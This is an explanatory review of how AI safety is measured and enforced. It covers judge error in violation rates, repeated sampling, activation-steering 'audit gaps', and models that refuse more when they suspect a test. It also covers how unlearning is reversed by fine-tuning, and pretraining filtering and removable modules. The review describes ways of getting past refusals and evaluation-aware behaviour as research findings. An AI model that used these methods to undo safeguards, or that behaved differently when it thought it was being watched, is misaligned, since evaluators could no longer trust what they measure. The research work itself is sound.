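measured rate = true rate × share of harmful answers caught + (1 − true rate) × share of harmless answers wrongly flagged

Suppose that 5% of a model's answers are harmful and the judge never flags a harmless one. The measured violation rate would be 3.4% if the judge catches 67% of harmful answers, and 1.5% if it catches 30%. False alarms matter more when violations are rare. If only 0.1% of answers are harmful and the judge catches 67% of them but also flags 1% of harmless answers, the measured rate would be about 1.1%, more than ten times the true rate. A difference between measured rates of 0.5% and 1% may therefore be due more to the judge's errors than to the model's behavior.

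Searching for refusal phrases is cruder, and it can be wrong in either direction. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested an attack that translates requests into less widely spoken languages, using 50 requests on each of three small models. A phrase search, which counts any answer without a refusal as a success, gave the attack a success rate of 96.0%. A Qwen3 model that judged how specific and convincing the answers were gave a rate of 2.7%. The researchers read the 50 selected answers from one model and found that 31 had just translated the request back into English.

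*Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* reports the opposite error, in which a phrase search labelled fewer than 1% of answers unsafe and missed most of the unsafe ones. The paper's language-model judge did much better. Its labels closely matched those of a person who labelled 185 of the answers without seeing the judge's labels.

Judges can be less reliable when the answers are strange, like the single-character replies in the study by Vishnubhotla and colleagues. For one model they tested, the judge Llama Guard 3 tended to report more harm as the text became less coherent. *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?* (2026) warns of the same problem when researchers alter a model's activations, because strong changes can damage its language before they change its behaviour. It recommends adding a second judge that scores whether the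 answer completes the harmful request.

Attacks can produce strange answers too. For *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people labelled 6,642 answers that four open-weight models had given to harmful requests, most of them under attack. StrongREJECT's trained judge had flagged all of these answers as harmful, but the labellers counted only 1,437 (22%) as harmful. On a balanced selection of the answers, four other judges did little better than chance on average.

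This is strong evidence that published attack success rates are often too high. It is much weaker evidence about low violation rates, because people labelled only answers that a judge had already flagged and never saw the harmful answers it missed. The selection also left out easy cases, such as plain refusals, so the judges would have looked more accurate on a normal set of answers.

A judge's errors can also depend on the type of harm. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that judges were better at spotting explicit harms such as violence than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance. A model could therefore get a low violation rate in a subject partly because the judge misses harmful answers.

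### What a test with no violations can rule out

Suppose that testers send a model 1,000 prompts, grade the answers perfectly and find no violations. If every prompt has the same probability p of producing one, independently of the others, the chance of a clean result is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. To find the largest rate that is still compatible with the result at the usual 95% confidence level, we set this chance to 5%:

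(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.3%

Dividing 3 by the number of prompts gives almost the same answer. A rate of 0.3% sounds tiny, but someone who makes 500 independent attempts at that rate will succeed at least once with probability

1 − (1 − 0.003)⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 78%

The 78% figure is a worst case, since the true violation rate could be much lower than 0.3%, or even zero. To lower the worst case for 500 attempts to 5%, the testers would need about 29,000 prompts with no violations.

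The assumption of independence is doubtful because some requests are much more likely to get past a model's refusals than others. Suppose a tenth of requests succeed 3% of the time and the rest never do, so the average is still 0.3%. Someone who sends 500 requests chosen at random still has a 78% chance of at least one success. Someone who picks one request at random and sends it 500 times has only a 10% chance, because they will almost certainly succeed if the request is in the vulnerable tenth and never succeed otherwise. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) distinguishes these two cases and uses a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for probabilities, to describe how the chance of success varies between requests.

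Real attackers don't fit either case very well. They usually want a specific thing and reword the request when the model refuses, so their later attempts may be more likely to work than their first. But a provider might block them long before the 500th attempt. The 0.3% limit also applies only to requests like those in the test, and attackers may send different ones, however many prompts the test includes.

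Nguyen, Menon and colleagues measured the effect of repetition by sending 50 harmful requests to the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model without any jailbreak. With one answer to each request, none of their three grading methods found a success. They then generated 100 answers to each request at a common default setting for randomness. The Qwen3 judge found at least one successful answer for half of the requests, and the researchers, reading the answers informally, found one for about 42%.

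If all 50 requests were equally likely to succeed, a rate of only 0.7% per attempt would be enough to explain the judge's result:

1 − (1 − 0.007)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 50%

At that rate, a test that sent each of the 50 requests once would find no violations about 70% of the time. The single-answer result was therefore unsurprising for a model that would eventually answer half of the requests.

Repeating a request also gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers has a 63% chance of flagging at least one in a set of 100. The phrase search counted all 50 requests as successes, but some of the answers were incoherent text containing words from the request. The model was also small and from 2023, so newer models may well do better.

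Nguyen, Menon and colleagues hypothesize that training may have made harmful answers improbable but not impossible. This would fit the view that refusal training blocks access to a capability, since a model that had lost the capability should not regain it on the fortieth attempt. But the researchers did not check whether the successful answers were correct.

### How close a refusing model is to complying

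Even a perfectly measured violation rate describes only how a model behaves when nobody has tampered with it. Two models might refuse the same requests even though one needs a much smaller internal change before it complies. *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails* (Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "audit gap" for the difference between what ordinary tests can certify and what such a change reveals.

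To show that an audit gap is possible, the researchers built models that have one. They started with three small open-weight models that already had safety training, and fine-tuned a harmful version of each. At one middle layer, they calculated the difference between the two versions' average activations on harmful prompts. They then trained a third version of each model to refuse harmful requests in normal use and otherwise behave like the original, but to comply when someone adds a small push to its activations. The push is in the direction of the calculated difference and about 6% of the activations' usual size.

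Ordinary tests did not reveal the change. The altered models gave harmful answers to direct harmful requests no more often than the originals did. Standard jailbreaks worked better on one altered model and worse on another, so they did not consistently reveal the change either. A classifier that read the models' activations without changing them gave the altered and original models nearly the same scores.

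The researchers then ran an attack that searched for its own push at the same layer. They limited its size to that of the original push but did not tell it the direction. The table shows how often each model gave harmful answers:

| Model | Original, asked directly | Altered, asked directly | Original, with push | Altered, with push |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0% | 0% | 3% | 54% |
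| Llama 3.2 3B | 2% | 0% | 9% | 86% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 13% | 5% | 48% | 82% |

Random pushes of the same size worked on at most 12% of prompts, so the altered models were not simply fragile. The violation rates for direct requests would have been misleading for Qwen, because they made the altered model look safer than the original.

The altered models also lost their refusals faster when the researchers fine-tuned them on harmful examples. They reached 80% compliance within five training steps, while the originals took 10 to 25.

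These results prove that an audit gap is possible, but not that it is common. Jiang and colleagues deliberately trained the weakness into the models and don't claim that normal training produces it. They also tested five released models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, including one whose safety training had already been removed. Of the other four, only Qwen2.5-7B complied significantly more often when pushed in the harmful direction than in a random one, on 16 of 60 prompts compared with 8. Still, the unaltered models in the table differ widely under the same kind of attack, from 3% for Gemma to 48% for Qwen, so even ordinary models may differ in how close they are to complying.

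An attacker needs access to a model's parameters to change its activations, so the gap matters most for open-weight models and models that someone might steal. It may sometimes matter for ordinary users too. The researchers' automated search for text to add to the prompt succeeded on 13 of 25 requests to the altered Llama model and 4 of 25 to the original.

### Models that recognise a test

A low violation rate is also less reassuring if the model behaves well only because it has recognised that it is being tested. Models that reason before answering sometimes write that they think someone is testing them. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) describes a case in which an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a leading model's alignment because the model so often made such remarks.

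In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, Zhuang and Aranguri (2026) ran Qwen3-32B 500 times on each of 55 harmful prompts. The model refused 34.7% of the time when its reasoning did not mention a test, and 79.8% of the time when it wrote that the user was testing its safety. When it wrote that the user was testing its abilities, such as how well it followed instructions, it refused 42.6% of the time.

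These are correlations, and the prompts probably explain some of the difference. A prompt that looks obviously dangerous may make the model more likely both to refuse and to suspect a test. Zhuang and Aranguri also inserted sentences about testing into reasoning that had none. This changed how often the model complied, but their paper is inconsistent about whether compliance rose or fell.

The model refused 44.7% of the time across all the runs. Even if writing about a test had caused the whole difference, the refusal rate without these remarks would have been 34.7%, so they raised it by at most 10 points. An error of that size would be serious in a safety test, though most of the model's refusals would remain. The researchers had also chosen the 55 prompts that made the model mention a test most often, so the effect on a typical test set should be smaller.

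Researchers can look for a causal effect by suppressing a model's recognition of tests and checking whether it refuses less. Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) show why the result is hard to interpret in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*. They identified 5,000 units whose activity differed most when a model was writing about being tested, and held each at its average value from the rest of the reasoning. In QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, this nearly eliminated remarks about testing and also reduced refusals.

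But refusals fell even in runs where the model would not have mentioned a test. Such remarks explained only 4–10% of the fall. About half came from an overlap between these units and the model's refusal direction. When the researchers preserved that component, refusals partly recovered. A drop in refusals after this kind of intervention therefore doesn't prove that the model had been behaving well because it suspected a test, since the intervention may have weakened its refusals directly.

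Counting how often a model mentions testing is not a reliable way to detect whether it recognizes a test either, because a model may respond to being tested without mentioning it. Heidari and colleagues studied six open-weight models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. In every model, they could use the activations to distinguish test prompts from ordinary conversations moderately well. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers showed no sign that it knew about the test. The models were hardly more likely to mention a test when the activations for a prompt looked most like those for a test.

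In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested 37 open-weight models and found that 24 could distinguish tests from ordinary use better than chance, though even the best did so only moderately well. Outright refusals fell by 5.8 points when a request was presented as hypothetical. Of 140 comparisons between ways of presenting HarmBench requests, 21 showed a significant difference. Chance alone would produce about seven at the usual 5% threshold, so some of the effects are probably real. But calling a request hypothetical also changes its stated purpose, and models can respond to that change without detecting a test.

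The evidence so far suggests that recognition can make a model look safer than it is, but doesn't show by how much. Most of this evidence comes from open-weight models, so developers of larger models can't assume that the effect is the same size in theirs.

### When a high rate overstates the danger

Many of these errors can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. A judge may count incoherent text as harmful, repeated attempts may give the judge more chances to mislabel a harmless response, and a test set may contain questions whose answers are easy to find elsewhere. A model can therefore have a high violation rate but provide little or no misuse uplift.

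For example, the weak models that scored above 80% on parts of HarmBench have a fault if their developers meant them to refuse, but blocking their answers would not stop anyone who could get the same help from another model. Similarly, a company that tried to reduce the violation rate of Model B in the earlier example would mostly be removing bad advice.

A low violation rate can mislead when someone uses it to rank models. A weak model that answers 20% of harmful requests may look ten times as dangerous as a strong one that answers 2%. But if the weak model's answers are useless and the strong model's are expert advice, the strong model is more dangerous.

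### What a more useful report would contain

Testers can avoid some of these problems by publishing more about the test. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many claims about which system is safer rest on success rates that measure different things. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues show how easily such a comparison can change. One of their attacks, which rewrites requests repeatedly, had a success rate 32 percentage points higher than another that uses a fictional setting. When they reduced the number of rewriting attempts and allowed the other attack more answers, the rewriting attack's success rate was 50 points lower.

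A report should therefore say what counts as a violation, how many attempts the testers made at each request and when they stopped. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues recommend showing how the share of successful requests rises with the number of attempts, and testing the unmodified requests with as many attempts as the jailbreak. They also recommend checking the judge against human labels on several kinds of attack and answer. When the violation rate is low, that check has to include answers the judge marked as harmless, because any missed violations would be among them. Reporting results separately for each subject would keep a good score on explosives from hiding a poor one on other weapons.

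Even a carefully measured violation rate should be reported with a capability score. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 refused malicious coding and computer-use requests about as often as other recent Claude models. That alone doesn't show whether the help it withheld has become more dangerous. Testing a helpful-only model's accuracy on the same requests would show how capable that help is, and testing a freely available model would show how much of it an attacker could get anyway. For models whose parameters might become public, testers could also report how much fine-tuning or manipulation of its internals it takes to make the model comply.

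Estimating risk requires information that testing a model can't provide. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) simulates risk from the number of people who try to cause harm, how long they keep trying, how their chance of success grows with time and how much damage each success does. It compares the results with and without safeguards, and includes the possibility that someone publishes a universal jailbreak partway through. A violation rate helps estimate only one of these quantities, the chance of success with safeguards in place. The same rate could be acceptable for a minor fraud that few people attempt but far too high for a weapon that could kill thousands.

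## What happens when the knowledge is removed instead?

A model that never learned a subject is a useful comparison for one trained to refuse requests about it, because rewording a request, suppressing refusals or fine-tuning on a few harmless examples can't supply missing knowledge. Researchers have tried both deleting knowledge from a trained model, called unlearning, and keeping it out during pretraining. Unlearning has mostly hidden the knowledge, much as refusal training does. Keeping it out during pretraining works better, though a user can sometimes add it back.

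### How one unlearning method works

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the WMDP test and a method for removing the knowledge it covers. The published test has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. The researchers held back 122 biology questions that they considered too sensitive to publish. Two models scored about the same on these as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning, so the public questions seem to be a reasonable proxy for more dangerous knowledge.

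The method is representation misdirection for unlearning, or RMU. It needs a "forget" set of texts on the hazardous subject, such as research papers, and a "retain" set of ordinary texts, such as Wikipedia articles. The developer then does the following:

1. Keep a frozen copy of the original model and choose one layer to work on.
2. Pick a random direction u in the space of that layer's activations, and use the same direction throughout.
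3. On forget texts, train the model to move its activations at that layer towards a large multiple of u.
4. On retain texts, train it to keep its activations close to those of the frozen copy.

Steps 3 and 4 each contribute a term to the loss:

forget loss = ‖trained model's activations − c × u‖²

retain loss = ‖trained model's activations − frozen copy's activations‖²

total loss = forget loss + α × retain loss

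The number c sets the size of the push, and α sets how strongly training protects everything else. After training, hazardous text produces a large, meaningless signal in the later layers, and the model tends to write gibberish. The model should process other text almost as it did before.

Test scores make it look as if the knowledge has been deleted. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) tested RMU on Zephyr, an open-weight model with 7 billion parameters. RMU cut the model's score on the WMDP biology questions from 64.4% to 29.9%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. The model's score on MMLU, which tests general knowledge, fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%.

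But the loss doesn't specify any fact about biology. A model can satisfy it by detecting hazardous text and adding a signal that overwhelms its usual activations, which leaves the knowledge in place. *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, an informal research note from 2024, tested this. It estimated the added signal by comparing the activations of the original and unlearned models on hazardous prompts, then stopped the unlearned model from producing it. The model wrote coherently again and regained about 71% of its lost score in biology and 45% in cybersecurity.

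The rest of the loss remained, so RMU may have done deeper damage too. The note suggests that training repurposed neurons that had helped with these subjects, but its tests of this were inconclusive. One of WMDP's creators wondered in response whether RMU should count as unlearning or as a robust kind of refusal.

The direction doesn't have to be random either. Huu-Tien, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond forgetting*, pushed activations on hazardous text in a direction associated with truthfulness. Mistral-7B's WMDP score fell from 55.7% to 25.0%, about as low as with a random direction. Its score on a multiple-choice test of common misconceptions rose from 28.2% to 34.1%, while its MMLU score fell from 59.6% to 53.0%. Other directions changed the model's sentiment or its tendency to refuse. A developer who makes a model unlearn a subject this way could therefore change unrelated behaviour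 without meaning to.

### Getting the knowledge back

Łucki and colleagues also compared unlearning directly with refusal training. They trained one copy of Zephyr to prefer refusals over correct answers on WMDP's hazardous subjects. They trained another with negative preference optimisation (NPO), an unlearning method that makes unwanted answers less likely. To score each copy, they took whichever answer option it gave the highest probability, so a copy inclined to refuse still had to choose. The table shows accuracy on the biology questions, in percent:

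| | RMU | NPO | Refusal training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 64.4 | 64.4 | 64.4 |
| After treatment | 29.9 | 29.5 | 27.9 |
| After suppressing a direction in each layer | 64.7 | 45.1 | 50.7 |
| After fine-tuning on 10 retain examples | 61.6 | 52.7 | 57.0 |
| Share of the loss recovered by that fine-tuning | 92% | 66% | 80% |

The ten examples came from text chosen to exclude the hazardous material, so they are very unlikely to have taught it. With 1,000 such examples, all three copies recovered fully. RMU, the leading unlearning method at the time, was easier to reverse than refusal training.

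The last column also shows knowledge of a dangerous subject before and after refusal training, which the research on refusal directions did not measure. The refusal-trained copy scored as low as the unlearned ones on a multiple-choice test, but its knowledge came back after training on other material. This is good evidence that refusal training blocks access to knowledge rather than removing it, at least in a small model trained to refuse a narrow set of subjects. The training also lowered the copy's MMLU score by more than eight points, to 49.7%, and the score was still only 51.2% after the researchers fine-tuned the copy on five hazardous examples.

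Simpler methods sometimes worked too. Doshi and Stickland (2024) found in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* that rewording the questions or including five worked examples in the prompt could raise an unlearned model's accuracy, in some cases more than tenfold. Training the model on unrelated data restored almost all of its original performance.

Fine-tuning on the forgotten subject itself is harder to interpret, because a higher score could mean that the model has learned the material again. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test that avoids this problem. It relies on a strict definition of removal. For example, a method has removed the fact that the World Health Organization began in 1948 only if the model's final parameters would have been the same, apart from the randomness of training, had the true year been 1949.

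To approximate this, they chose facts that a person couldn't work out from one another, such as the years of unrelated events. They made the model unlearn all of them, retrained it on four-fifths, and tested it on the rest. Learning when one event happened doesn't reveal when another did. If the score on the untouched fifth rises back to its old level, those facts must have been in the model all along. They calculated

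recovery rate = unlearned model's accuracy after retraining / original model's accuracy after the same retraining

For knowledge from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with all three methods tested, including RMU. This rate somewhat overstates how much knowledge survived, because guessing also earns points. If the original model scored 65%, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of 57.2%. Guessing alone would earn 25%, so the model would have kept 32.2 of its original 40 points above chance, or about 80%.

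Stronger unlearning did not solve the problem. In a test on the dates of events, Deeb and Roger applied RMU so strongly that the model's accuracy on knowledge it was supposed to keep fell to 25%. Retraining still brought back much of what it was supposed to forget.

They did find one apparent success. They fine-tuned a model on the birth years of invented people, then made it unlearn them. With two of the methods, the recovery rate was below 35%. They also retrained a model that had never seen the birth years, and its accuracy on those left out of the retraining reached at most 31.2%. A model that had really lost the facts should perform similarly. But the facts had been in the model only briefly, and fine-tuning may store them more superficially than pretraining does. Testing on freshly taught facts could therefore make an unlearning method look better than it is.

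The test could also miss knowledge that remains in the model if a method hid every fact separately, because retraining on some facts might not reveal the others. And the test works only for isolated facts, since a skill such as programming is hard to divide into parts that can be learned independently.

### Unlearning since 2024

Newer methods have improved on these results, but the problem is not solved. *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), a survey, calls current solutions immature and says that most trade off practicality, completeness and robustness. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) still treats the study by Łucki and colleagues as the most thorough test of unlearning under attack. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) reports that current methods are easy to reverse, sometimes accidentally, by fine-tuning a model for a harmless purpose. Its own method left the model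 with markedly lower accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions after an attack.

More selective methods may do better. *unlearning needs to be more selective progress report* describes filtering irrelevant information out of the activations before calculating how to change the model. In a comment on the report, a researcher says that WMDP accuracy fell from 40% to 28% with little effect on other text, and that fine-tuning on loosely related material did not easily restore it. This early result suggests that the failures of 2024 were partly due to the methods, not only to the nature of the task.

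### Leaving the subject out of pretraining

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) filtered material related to biological threats out of the training text, then trained several models from scratch. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens.

Their filter has up to two stages. They first had a language model extract key terms from 24,453 scientific papers on hazardous biology. A program then searched every training document for these terms, which takes little computation, and kept any document with fewer than two of them, more than 90% of the total. In the second stage, a small classifier read the remaining documents and decided which to remove. Running the classifier took about 0.83% as much computation as training a model, and the whole filtering run took a day and a half on 80 processors.

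The researchers tested two filters. Both removed every flagged document from the main part of pretraining, 8.42% of the total, but they differed in a shorter final phase that uses higher-quality text. There, the strong filter again removed every flagged document, 9.36% of the total, while the weak filter removed only those that a classifier also identified as suspect, 4.96% of the total. The classifier therefore classified about 47% of the flagged documents in that phase as harmless, which suggests that a filter that relies on key terms alone can discard nearly as much ordinary science as suspect material.

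Filtering caused no measurable loss of ability outside biology. The filtered models did no better than chance on WMDP biology questions when they had to complete them without seeing the options. They did somewhat better when they could see the options.

The filtered models also behaved differently from unlearned models under further training. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles did not increase their hazardous knowledge. The same fine-tuning quickly undid circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's activations when it detects the subject. When the researchers fine-tuned the filtered models on the hazardous papers themselves, the models substantially resisted the attack throughout its 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. Fine-tuning typically undoes earlier safeguards within a few hundred steps.

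The filtered models are the clearest available example of a missing capability, and refusal-trained models behave differently. Training on ten harmless examples restored most of what Łucki and colleagues' refusal-trained model appeared to have lost, whereas thousands of steps of harmless training restored nothing to the filtered models. The two studies used different base models and procedures, but those differences could hardly explain such a large contrast.

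This resistance has limits. The attack used about 0.06% as much text as the model's original training, and anyone able to run 100 steps of fine-tuning can probably run many more. O'Brien and colleagues expect good data to be harder to obtain, because creating WMDP's datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 and really dangerous material would take rarer expertise to assemble. They also note that they tested small models without instruction training, mostly on multiple-choice questions.

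Filtering also seems to work better for some problems than others. When other researchers filtered toxic and generally harmful text out of pretraining data, their models were not consistently harder to attack. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because toxicity takes no precise knowledge. A model can insult someone without having been trained on any particular document, but it can hardly explain an obscure laboratory technique unless some training document described it. On this view, filtering can reduce a model's capability in technical subjects but does little to reduce its willingness to produce harmful text.

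### Supplying the missing facts

A model that lacks a fact can still use it if someone provides it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of hazardous biology papers and tested their models with and without the relevant abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well when they were given the abstract. An assistant that can search the web could find such passages by itself, so filtering protects least when the dangerous information is easy to find.

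Filtered models with circuit breaking resisted answering even when given the abstract, because circuit breaking interferes with the model's use of the subject wherever the information comes from. However, no combination of defenses stopped an attacker who fine-tuned the model and then supplied the abstract.

Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, had predicted this problem. They argue that even perfect unlearning can't stop a model from doing something forbidden, because language models learn from their prompts. Their example starts from simple features:

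- A cat has ears, eyes and a tail.
- A tiger is a cat that is big and striped.
- A zebra is big and striped, and it gallops.

Suppose a developer deletes the concept of a tiger from a model. The model still has the concept of a cat, and it still needs "big" and "striped" to represent zebras. A user can therefore describe a big striped cat, give it any name, and ask the model to reason about it. Deleting "big" and "striped" as well would prevent this, but the model could then no longer represent zebras. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers will always need to filter requests and answers, however good unlearning becomes.

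The user in the example supplies a definition, but a model that reasons well enough might work it out alone. People developed every existing dangerous technology from facts that were not themselves dangerous, so in principle a model could too. This would be like splitting a harmful task into permitted questions, except that the model would combine the pieces.

How much this matters in practice depends on the kind of knowledge. The tiger follows from its features by definition, but much of chemistry and biology can't be derived from general principles in that way. People found out by experiment, often over years, how to grow a particular organism or make a reaction succeed, and reasoning alone may leave many possibilities open. A model that has to rediscover such details would probably make more mistakes than one trained on them, and its user might not be able to spot them. Removing knowledge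 is less effective in computer security, because a model with access to software can easily test its guesses.

Neither study measures whether a model can rederive removed knowledge. *UnUnlearning* makes a conceptual argument without an experiment, and the open-book questions in *Deep Ignorance* were deliberately trivial for anyone who had read the abstract. They show that a filtered model can read and repeat a fact, but not whether it can do the harder task of combining supplied facts into a long and difficult plan without an expert's background knowledge. Removal is likely to protect less against this as models get better at reasoning, so a developer would have to test each new model.

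### Confining a subject to removable parts

Filtering produces a single model with a fixed gap in its knowledge, so a developer who wanted a version for vaccine researchers would have to train a second model. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) propose avoiding this with a method called gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM). The company AE Studio developed it in collaboration with Anthropic.

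Before training begins, the developer adds a small group of extra neurons, called a module, to every MLP layer for each sensitive subject. On virology text, the model uses both its general parameters and the virology module to predict the next token, but training updates the module more often than the general parameters, which it sometimes freezes completely. Knowledge of virology therefore collects in the module. On general text, training occasionally switches on a random module so that the model works well with or without it. Afterwards, the developer can delete the module for most users and keep it for approved ones. With four modules, one training run produces 2⁴ = 16 possible versions of the model.

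Roland and colleagues measured knowledge by how well a model predicts text, using a quantity they call the compute ratio:

compute ratio = share of a standard model's training run needed to reach the same prediction error

A model with a ratio of 0.5 on virology predicts virology text as well as the standard model did halfway through its training.

The researchers began with a 26-million-parameter model trained on children's stories with labelled topics. When they deleted the module for a topic, the model performed almost the same as one that had never been trained on that topic. They then trained an 800-million-parameter model on web pages, code and scientific papers, plus material on four sensitive subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised code. Each sensitive subject had about 40 million tokens, compared with 16 billion for everything else.

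In the larger model, deleting a module removed knowledge of its subject nearly as well as filtering would have. The model did better than the filtered models on the sensitive subjects whose modules were kept, and it performed close to a standard model on general text. But the general score combines many kinds of text, so it could hide a loss in ordinary biology, the neighbouring subject most at risk from removing virology.

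The researchers also fine-tuned the models on the removed subjects to see whether the knowledge would return. GRAM resisted relearning about as well as filtering did. A model treated with MaxEnt, an unlearning method, regained almost all of the knowledge, which matches the pattern from 2024.

Researchers trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, to test the effect of scale. GRAM's results were close to those of filtering at every size. After virology knowledge was removed, larger models fell further behind standard models of the same size on virology and regained less when fine-tuned. But they still predicted virology text better than the smaller models did. Removal may therefore leave a future model with less knowledge than it could have had but more than today's models have, and an attacker would care about the absolute amount.

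GRAM's one clear advantage over filtering was that it worked better with missing labels. When half of the training data had no subject labels, filtering treated that half as harmless and let the model learn from it. GRAM left all its modules on for that half, and much of the sensitive knowledge still ended up in the right module. This could matter a good deal because real training data is imperfectly labelled, but the researchers removed labels at random, and real errors would be harder to handle.

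Another approach is to train a model on filtered data and then add the sensitive knowledge back through small detachable adapters, known as LoRA. It did about as well as GRAM in the main tests but got worse when several adapters were active at once.

All of this is some way from practical use. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* says the company has not used GRAM in any production model and may never do so. The largest model tested has 5 billion parameters, and predicting text about virology isn't the same as answering a question about it. The researchers have not yet worked out how to turn a GRAM model into an assistant. Anthropic also warns that some dangerous knowledge may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate. The idea has still attracted interest for open-weight models, since a developer could delete the sensitive modules before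 releasing the rest. According to AE Studio's *GRAM momentum edition*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has named it as one of the promising ways to make such releases safer.

### Should capability control be a separate goal?

Developers usually treat limits on dangerous abilities as part of alignment, the effort to make a model follow human intentions and values. Siddiqui and colleagues argue for separating the two. Alignment depends on context, because an answer that is right for a teacher may be wrong for someone planning an attack. An attacker can exploit this by inventing a harmless context. Capability control would set limits that hold in every context, so no stated purpose could unlock information such as detailed instructions for making a pathogen more lethal.

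Treating limits on capability as a separate goal, rather than one more part of post-training, would also lead developers to look beyond post-training methods, which mostly suppress abilities, and consider the training data and the systems around the model. Siddiqui and colleagues think that controlling the training data is the most robust defence for open-weight models, whose users can switch off everything else.

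One objection is that a perfectly aligned model would need no such limits, since it would never help an attacker. That may be true, but it would still have to judge people's intentions from what they type, and it could be deceived. Another objection is that knowledge is too interconnected to remove. Siddiqui and colleagues reply that even imperfect removal makes an attack harder, which is enough to stop many people. *Deep Ignorance* supports this reply, because its filtered models could relearn the subject in principle, but restoring that knowledge would take far more effort than getting it from a model that merely refuses.

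The harder objection is that unlearning can also remove knowledge people need for legitimate work. An early version of the method in *The WMDP Benchmark* left Zephyr's knowledge of college biology and computer science largely intact, but sharply reduced its knowledge of introductory virology and computer security. Medical students need to know virology, and anyone who runs a network needs to know security. Li and colleagues did not try to unlearn hazardous chemistry because they were unsure whether the benefit would justify the damage to general ability. They also warn that unlearning security knowledge may hurt defenders as much as attackers.

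A mistaken refusal is easier to correct than missing knowledge. If a model refuses too many biology questions, the developer can retrain it or change its instructions, and a user can sometimes explain the misunderstanding. These fixes don't help if the model never learned the biology. Removal might also weaken other safeguards. Siddiqui and colleagues cite research suggesting that a model trained without examples of harmful material represents it less well, which can make the model harder to control later. A model trained on little virology may fail to identify dangerous questions about it.

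Li and colleagues and GRAM's developers both suggest restricting the full model to approved users, which would reduce these drawbacks. Most people would get a model without knowledge of the sensitive subject, while a vetted laboratory would get the full one. This gives up the idea of a limit that holds in every context, though the developer would at least check who qualifies. Vetting also favours people with an institution behind them, which many students, independent security researchers and scientists in poorer countries lack.

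The case for removal is strongest for specialised knowledge that few people need and that could be used to cause mass casualties, especially in models that anyone can download. It is much weaker in cybersecurity, where defenders need most of what attackers know. If a model stays on its developer's servers, refusals and classifiers can limit misuse of such knowledge without removing it for everyone, and the developer can keep adjusting them after release.
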